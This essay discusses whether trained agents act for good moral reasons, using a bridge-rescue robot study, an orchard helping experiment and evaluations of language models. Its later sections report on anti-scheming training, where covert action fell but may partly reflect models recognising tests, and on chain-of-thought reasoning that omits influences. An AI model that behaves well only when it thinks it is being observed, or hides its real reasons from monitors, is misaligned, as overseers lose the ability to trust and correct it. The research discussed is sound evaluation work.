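Dargasz suggests that the moral judge might be a group of people with a stake in the system. Suppose they all work for the delivery company and want packages to arrive on time. They have taught the robot to rescue drowning people. When it rescues a woman who had climbed over the company's fence, they object: "You should have continued your delivery, because she was trespassing." The robot adds this rule and ranks it above rescue. The next time a trespasser falls into the water, the robot continues its delivery, the trespasser drowns, and the judge doesn't object. Because the judge applies the same rule every time, the robot's feedback contains no sign of a mistake.

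The robot's action is not justifiable, because a person's life matters far more than a fence. Following the reasons it had learned doesn't make the action justified either, because only normative reasons count here. The robot has a powerful normative reason to rescue the trespasser, since it has learned that drowning people need help. Her trespassing is a reason to ask her to leave, but not to let her drown. So even the reasons the robot has favour rescuing her over driving on.

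This makes the robot worse off in one respect than a robot whose judge never mentioned swimmers. On Lord's account, the untaught robot doesn't have the reason to rescue, so it is justified in driving on if it is carrying medicine. By teaching the first robot only part of the truth, its judge made it able to act against that reason. On Kiesewetter's account, neither robot would be justified in driving on, because both detect the swimmer.

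A better defence of the robot appeals to its evidence about the judge. If the judge had been right in fifty earlier cases, that would usually be a good reason to believe the judge in the fifty-first. Perspectivists think a doctor can be justified in giving a lethal drug if all her evidence indicates that it is a cure, so perhaps misleading moral evidence can justify an agent too.

An example from Sliwa suggests when being taught a reason isn't enough to justify acting on it. A doctor you have always found reliable tells you to cure your headache with a spoonful of cyanide. It would be irrational just to believe him, because you have other evidence about cyanide to weigh against his word. You could at least ask him why he thinks it would help. Similarly, a human lifeguard whose supervisor told her to leave trespassers in the water would know enough about drowning to see that this must be wrong.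 The supervisor's good record wouldn't justify her in obeying, and it would be a poor excuse.

The robot has nothing to weigh against the judge's word, and it can't ask for an explanation. If it were the sort of thing we blame, it would have a much better excuse than the lifeguard. But that excuse depends on what the robot can't do, and isn't a reason to leave anyone to drown. Most plausibly, the robot isn't justified, and it is excused only if it makes sense to excuse a robot.

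Most of the blame belongs to the people who taught the robot. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills considers whether someone who trusts moral testimony can pass blame, or requests for justification, back to the speaker. She explores the possibility that the two share agency. This fits the lifeguard and her supervisor fairly well, since each could have refused to go along with the policy. It fits the robot much less well, since the robot can report that it drove on because the woman was trespassing, but only the judge could be expected to defend the rule.

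Even a well-meaning judge can mislead the robot on controversial questions. In another of Sliwa's examples, Eleanor becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend says so. Thoughtful people disagree about this, and a different friend might have convinced her of the opposite. Sliwa concludes that testimony isn't a reliable guide in such cases. The robot can reasonably learn from almost anyone that it should rescue drowning people, because that rule isn't controversial. It is much harder to decide whether to rescue one person at the risk of pushing another off the bridge. If a panel of eleven judges favoured the rescue by six votes to five, the robot would receive the same correction as if they had been unanimous.

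### Two robots with the same rules

Two robots, Ada and Ben, both have the rescue rule and the waiting rule, with rescue ranked first. Ada learned these over several crossings. Ben has never met a person, but engineers have copied Ada's rules and ranking into it. The robots are otherwise identical. Each encounters a swimmer and turns back.

By Baum and colleagues' definition, both are justified, because they have the same reasons. Requiring that they act because of those reasons doesn't distinguish them either, since the same label triggers the same rule in both. Aristotle's claim that nobody has any chance of becoming good without practice is most naturally read as being about how people acquire a good character, and robots may be able to acquire the relevant dispositions in other ways.

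*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* mentions the view that people who merely take somebody's word for a claim don't deserve credit for working it out. By that standard, Ada deserves very little credit, because the judge was installing the rules one at a time and the judge's report already contained both halves of each rule. Ada did slightly more work to reach the priority, since it had to combine the judge's report with a record of what it had been acting on.

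A person who had reflected on her mistakes would deserve more credit for what she had learned. But if a perfect copy of her could explain and apply the same moral ideas just as well, it would understand them too. Her past efforts might make her more admirable, but they wouldn't make her next rescue more justified than the copy's.

History does matter if an agent relies on a source it can't check. Suppose Ben's rules came instead from a technician who paired labels with duties at random and happened to produce the same two rules in the same order. Ben would still rescue the swimmer because somebody was drowning, and that fact would still favour the rescue. But Ben wouldn't know that it ought to rescue anyone, because its rules would be right only by chance, like the sentence in Aristotle's example. If robots can have moral knowledge, Ada might have it, because its rules came from a reliable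 judge.

This difference affects moral worth more than justification. If an action has moral worth only when the agent knows that it is right, as Sliwa thinks, Ada's rescue could have a worth that Ben's lacks, even though the two robots are now exactly alike. The origin of an agent's rules would matter less if the agent had understanding. Unlike either robot, a woman who woke up after a blow to the head with a new conviction that she should rescue people could think about what drowning does to them and see that the conviction was sound.

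Engineers also have a practical reason to ask where the rules came from. With 20 labels and 20 duties, a random pairing has a 1 in 400 chance of matching any particular good rule, so they shouldn't expect the technician's next rule to be good. They could be more confident in a rule from Ada's judge. But if they copy Ada's rules into Ben, Ada's record is also evidence about Ben. If Ada has rescued 99 of the last 100 swimmers, they can expect much the same of Ben in the same surroundings, even though Ben has never rescued anyone.

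## Tests of which reasons trained agents respond to

Engineers who watch a robot only at sunny crossings can't tell whether it waits for people or for their shadows, no matter how many crossings they watch. To find out what an agent responds to, they need to test it in situations where the rival explanations predict different behaviour, or look inside it.

| Test | Example at the bridge | View it bears on | Result that would count against successful learning |
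|---|---|---|---|
| **Change only the morally relevant fact** | Replace the person with a post that casts the same shadow | The agent must act because of good reasons | The robot still waits |
| **Change only an irrelevant fact** | Let the swimmer fall in somewhere else | The facts alone justify an action, and learning only makes right acts more frequent | The robot rescues fewer people |
| **Raise the cost of acting well** | Make the rescue a longer detour | The agent must act because of good reasons, or deserve credit | The robot gives up at a trivial cost, or is just as stubborn about everything else |
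| **Inspect or alter the internal process** | Read the robot's rules, then delete one | Reading tests whether the agent has the reason, and deleting tests whether it acts because of it | The rule is missing, or deleting it changes nothing |

The last result needs some care, because a robot with two good reasons to wait might still wait after losing one of them.

### The robot in its own world

Dargasz built a version of the bridge world and used the correction method to train a robot in it. The world is a 7-by-7 grid with one bridge. One person crosses the bridge, while another walks along the southern shore until they reach a dangerous spot and fall in. That person drowns after a fixed time, which the robot can't observe.

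Three neural networks control the robot's movements. One learned to make deliveries and another to rescue people, each over 3,000 practice episodes. The third learned over 30,000 single-move trials to predict which moves would push somebody off the bridge. A programmed judge then corrected the robot for 100 episodes, after which it had both moral rules and ranked rescue first.

Dargasz placed the trained robot in chosen situations and watched a display of its reasoning. When someone was on the bridge and no one was in the water, the robot derived a duty not to push and stood still for one move. When there was only a swimmer, it derived a duty to rescue and went to help. When there was someone in both places, it put the rescue first and drove onto the occupied bridge. Its duties and movements therefore changed with the morally relevant facts. The networks could have failed this test because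 they receive only a map, but the rules were very unlikely to fail because the simulation gives them correct labels.

For comparison, she trained a second robot without explicit moral rules. It learned by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which combines rewards for deliveries, rescues and not pushing people. She trained it for 30,000 episodes with an ethical weight of 3.45. This was slightly below the 3.56 she had calculated was needed for the whole world, but the robot still behaved well. She then tested both robots for 1,000 episodes and ran similar tests in worlds with two bridges.

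| World | Robot with learned rules | Robot with moral rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **One bridge, as in training** | 631 rescues in 631 episodes with someone in the water; 44 pushes | 874 rescues in 874 such episodes; no pushes |
| **Two bridges, as in training** | 536 rescues in 537 such episodes; 17 pushes | 877 rescues in 877 such episodes; no pushes |
| **The same two bridges, but the person falls in elsewhere** | 99 rescues in 396 such episodes; no pushes | 61 rescues in 791 such episodes; 7 pushes |
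| **A person blocks one bridge in training and the other in the test** | 1,000 deliveries; 438 pushes | 477 deliveries; 195 pushes |

In the first world, the number of episodes in which the robot with learned rules pushed somebody exactly matched the number in which it detected a conflict between its duties, because it was following its ranking. The robot with moral rewards waited for the bridge to clear, since in this simulation it could wait and still reach the swimmer in time.

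The reward-trained robot also learned where the second person would fall in, so it went there and waited. The other robot often ended the episode by completing its delivery before anyone fell in, so its perfect record of 631 rescues excludes anyone who would have fallen in a moment later.

### Moving the swimmer

Where somebody falls into the water makes no moral difference, so changing the place is a good test of which reasons a robot responds to. Both robots failed when Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the southern shore to one of the bridges. The robot with learned rules saved people in 25% of the episodes in which it should have, and the other robot did so in about 8%.

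The first robot still had the right rule. It registered that someone was drowning, derived the duty to rescue them, and gave control to its rescue network, which steered it towards the old spot. Reading only its rules would not have revealed the fault. This is a serious failure on the view that an agent must act because of its reasons, since Mantel requires that the agent be able to carry out the action as well as recognise the relevant fact. The robot could recognise a drowning person anywhere but had mainly learned to drive to one place.

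Retraining the rescue network for 7,000 episodes solved the problem, and the other two networks needed no changes. The reward-trained robot needed a new ethical weight and a new policy. Dargasz reasonably counts this as an advantage of separate parts. She also points out that training in more varied worlds could have prevented the failure, so the failure doesn't rule out that the design can learn to rescue people in general.

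### A duty with no effect

The robot failed worse in the test with blocked bridges. In training, a person always stood on the left bridge, and the robot learned to cross by the right one. When Dargasz moved the person to the right bridge, the robot kept using it and pushed somebody off in 438 of 1,000 episodes, without detecting any conflict between duties.

The robot pushed people even though no rescue outweighed its duty not to. The network meant to enforce this duty had never been trained on cases with a person on the right bridge, so it failed to detect the danger. By Baum and colleagues' definition, these pushes were neither justifiable nor justified, because the robot's own reasons were against them. The robot did not act on the duty it had derived, although Dargasz says the design ensures that it does. Only the record of collisions showed this failure.

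The same experiments also help to show whether a moral reason changed which actions the delivery network chose or only prevented it from carrying them out. When Dargasz trained the network without the filter and then switched the filter on, the robot repeatedly tried to enter the blocked left bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When she trained it with the filter on, it learned to use the free bridge and delivered every time.

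The delivery network had learned only that the left bridge was closed, although its behavior could look like the result of persuasion. After Dargasz moved the person and retrained the enforcing network, the delivery network still headed for the right bridge. The robot no longer pushed anyone, but it completed only 586 of 1,000 deliveries and sometimes wandered into the water. It completed every delivery only after she retrained the delivery network too.

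### What the robot takes its duties to be

An agent can also have the right rule but learn the wrong way to follow it. Dargasz's judge expected the robot to stay off an occupied bridge and to stop if it was already on one. But the robot's network had learned from a penalty for actually pushing people, so the robot entered the bridge whenever it could avoid a collision. The judge also expected the robot to start by rescuing whoever had fallen in first, but it started with the nearest person, who could be someone it had just pushed in.

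The judge therefore objected to some of the robot's behaviour even after the robot's rules matched the judge's. The robot disregarded this feedback because it already had the rule the judge was reporting. Reading the robot's rules wouldn't reveal the disagreement, since both would state the duty in the same words.

### Ignoring the odds

Dargasz also tested the robot in a world with random outcomes. She started it 1,000 times in the hard situation, with one person drowning and another in the way. Driving onto the bridge had a 50% chance of pushing the second person in, and the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning after each move. The robot always hurried. It completed 761 rescues and pushed somebody in 456 times. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30%, rescues fell to 413 and it pushed somebody in 450 times.

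These figures give a rough estimate of what waiting would have achieved. If the bridge clears after one move, waiting exposes the swimmer to one more chance of drowning. If that chance is 10%, the 761 rescues would fall to about 685. Hurrying then gains 76 rescues but involves 456 pushes, or six for each extra rescue. At 30%, hurrying gains about 124 rescues, or one for every 3.6 people pushed. The robot may pull some of those people out again, but a judge could reasonably think that these odds matter, and the robot cannot take them into account.

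Dargasz accepts that this is a limitation. She defends the ranking by arguing that the judge doesn't know the odds, so putting rescue first is sound reasoning. She thinks the reward-trained robot's decision to wait was *overfitting*, which means learning features of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. A robot that has learned how long swimmers last in one simulation shouldn't rely on that in a real river.

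Dargasz is right about the river, but inside the simulation the reward-trained robot had the better evidence. It had learned from experience that there was time to wait, so a perspectivist could say it was justified in waiting there. A fair test would be to train it in worlds where the time people take to drown varies, and check whether it becomes more cautious. Dargasz couldn't do this because her method for calculating the ethical weight works only in worlds without chance.

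She suggests letting the robot learn rules about priorities. One rule could put waiting first if some safe move leaves the expected success of the rescue above a threshold, and another could reverse the order if none does. A judge could then see the threshold among the robot's reasons and criticize it. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold, and she hasn't tested the idea.

She also argues that evaluators can't tell from scores alone, such as the number of rescues, whether a robot's actions are justifiable, and that they should examine its reasoning. However, she examined the robot's reasoning by comparing its rules with those of the judge that taught it, so a robot taught by a wicked judge would have passed. Scores can reveal some of what this comparison misses, and she gives them a similar role, as a sign that the judge should reconsider.

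A human judge would be a harder test than a program whose judgments never change. Jahn and colleagues report two working prototypes of their extended design, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They plan to run studies with human overseers and to measure how much the moral guidance reduces an agent's usefulness.

### Helping at a price

Psychologists can measure how much an animal wants something by making it press a lever 2 times for a reward, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and noting when it stops. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* adapts this idea to moral motives. It suggests that an agent that helps for a moral reason should be less sensitive to increases in how much it must give up to help than one that helps for another reason.

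In a simulated orchard, a tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it. A short agent can reach only shrubs, grasps fruit on 30% of its tries, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't see which fruit is yellow. The tall agent helps the short agent if the short agent tries and fails to take a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

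The researchers made helping harder on the agents by separating the yellow fruit from the red with a desert where nothing grows. A longer crossing meant more time without food. The desert's size ranged from 0 to 15 in training and from 0 to 20 in testing, so some test deserts were larger than any in training.

They gave the tall agent an aversion to being better off than its partner. Its adjusted reward was

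*r* − β × max(*T* − *S*, 0),

where *r* is its reward from eating, and *T* and *S* are running totals of the tall and short agents' rewards, in which older rewards count for less. If *T* is 10 and *S* is 4, an agent with β = 0.75 loses 4.5 points and an agent with β = 0.25 loses 1.5. The researchers trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

The agent with the strongest aversion helped most as the desert grew, and the agent with intermediate aversion helped less. The third gave no help once helping required a greater sacrifice. The measure therefore ranked the agents in the order expected from their rewards.

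The researchers don't conclude that the first agent was the most moral, since an agent might keep helping because it is inflexible about everything. Testing this requires a control in which the same agents face a rising penalty for doing something morally neutral. If the first agent crossed the desert just as persistently for no moral purpose, its persistence would not be evidence of a moral motive. The researchers didn't run this control, and they say they "cannot conclude anything yet" about the agents' moral cognition.

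Even with that control, the test would better measure how strongly the tall agent is motivated to help than why it helps. The formula penalizes inequality, which the tall agent could also reduce by eating less. An agent that cared about its partner's hunger would have no reason to do that. The researchers could give the tall agent a button that destroys some of its own fruit and see whether it presses the button as readily as it helps.

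On Markovits's view, an agent that stops helping at a desert of size 12 may still have helped for the right reason at size 4. Her example is a dog lover who deserves credit for rescuing strangers, although he would have left them if his dog had needed him. Giving up would count heavily against learning only if helping was still so easy that almost any decent motive would have been enough to continue.

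### Moral competence in language models

Language models are harder to test because they are trained on a vast amount of human writing about morality, so they may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Julia Haas, who co-wrote the orchard study, calls this the *facsimile problem* in a 2026 roadmap in *Nature* with Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues. They also warn that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and that a model used worldwide has to deal with people who hold different moral views.

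The paper distinguishes moral *performance*, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral *competence*, which is being able to give them for appropriate reasons. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, the paper argues that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". So even someone who thinks that only the facts justify an action has a reason to care about competence. The paper recommends both adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, and tests that look for positive signs of competence.

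In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's response identifies the morally relevant features of a scenario, weighs them, gives the reasons those features provide, reaches a coherent judgement, and identifies when more information is needed. The researchers object that most benchmarks present a tidy scenario with the moral features already highlighted and check only the verdict.

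In the study, models generally did better than ordinary people on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. The models were from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models, but the design still matters. A model that reasons well only after someone has pointed out the relevant features is rather like the bridge robot, which depends on its designers for labels.

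A model's explanation can be good and still have nothing to do with its verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize the usual focus on whether models match human judgements. According to *Position* (2026), they also found that even studies of models' justifications mostly check for consistency or ask for subjective ratings, and don't test whether the reasoning supports the final decision. In the terms of Turri's jurors, such studies can show that a model has good evidence but not that it uses the evidence properly.

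*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure competence by structural conditions instead of by comparison with people, which would avoid having to decide whose morality is correct before the test. But passing can't show that an agent has good reasons, since the robot whose judge taught it to abandon trespassers could apply its rules perfectly consistently. A failure would be more informative. If a model's answers treat a promise as decisive in one case and irrelevant in another that differs only in the names, the model probably wasn't responding to the promise.

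### Explained principles and the presence of an examiner

Some developers teach language models principles together with the reasons for them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains the reasoning behind much of its guidance so that a model can apply that reasoning to cases nobody foresaw. OpenAI uses *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to recall a written policy and reason about it before answering.

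Good behaviour in a model trained on principles and their explanations doesn't show that the explanations contributed anything. Researchers could test whether they did by training one copy of the model on the principles with their explanations, a second on the principles alone, and a third on the principles with the explanations shuffled. If all three did equally well in unfamiliar cases, the first copy would probably have learned what to do without learning the reasons for it.

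OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* in September 2025. They taught two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to follow written principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding or distorting relevant information. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 environments, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

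However, the models' reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert action and that its absence increased it. They concluded that it might explain part of the improvement. A model that behaves honestly because somebody is watching is like Kant's merchant, who treats customers honestly out of self-interest.

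Suppose the training only made o3 recognise tests, and that o3 always behaved well when it recognised one and otherwise acted covertly 13% of the time, as before. It would then have to recognise about 97% of the tests to bring its rate of covert action down to 0.4%. If it had already recognised some tests before training, the required share would be even higher. Test awareness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless models recognise many more tests than they mention.

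This matters even to someone who cares only about the facts, because nobody wants a model that behaves well only during tests. Researchers can check whether the model acts covertly more often when it believes a situation is real. If the rate stayed at 0.4% whatever the model believed, that would be much better evidence that it had learned to respond to something other than being tested.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

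Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. If it accurately reported a model's motivating reasons, engineers could learn them by reading it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested its accuracy by changing an irrelevant fact. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an accurate chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

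So when these models' reasoning left out a consideration, that was poor evidence that it hadn't influenced them. In Baum, Köhl and Schmidt's hiring case, a model's reasoning could therefore omit the applicant's race and still give little assurance that race hadn't affected its decision.

Hints are a special case, though, because a model can follow one without working anything out. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated this kind of test with hints too complicated to use without intermediate steps, and the models' reasoning nearly always showed when they had used the hints. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a larger set of tests, in which monitors that read a model's reasoning detected far more than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

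A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of a model's reasons when the model needs it to reach the decision. Many moral decisions don't require one. A model can refuse to help a poisoner without any intermediate steps, and the reasons it writes down may play no part in the refusal. But a model would find it much harder to carry out a long plan to deceive an auditor without writing some of it down.

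The bridge robot's stated reasons are more reliable in one respect, because its display shows the rule that produces the duty. But when Dargasz moved the swimmer, the display would have correctly shown that the robot had changed course to rescue a drowning person, while wrongly implying that it was heading toward them. The rescue network was taking it to an empty stretch of shore.

Evaluators can check a stated reason by changing the facts it mentions. Suppose a model recommends a patient for a kidney and says that her medical need was decisive. Evaluators could reduce her need, change nothing else, and ask again. They could then restore her need and change only her postcode. If the first change made no difference and the second reversed the recommendation, the model did not base its recommendation on her need, even if it explained well why need matters.
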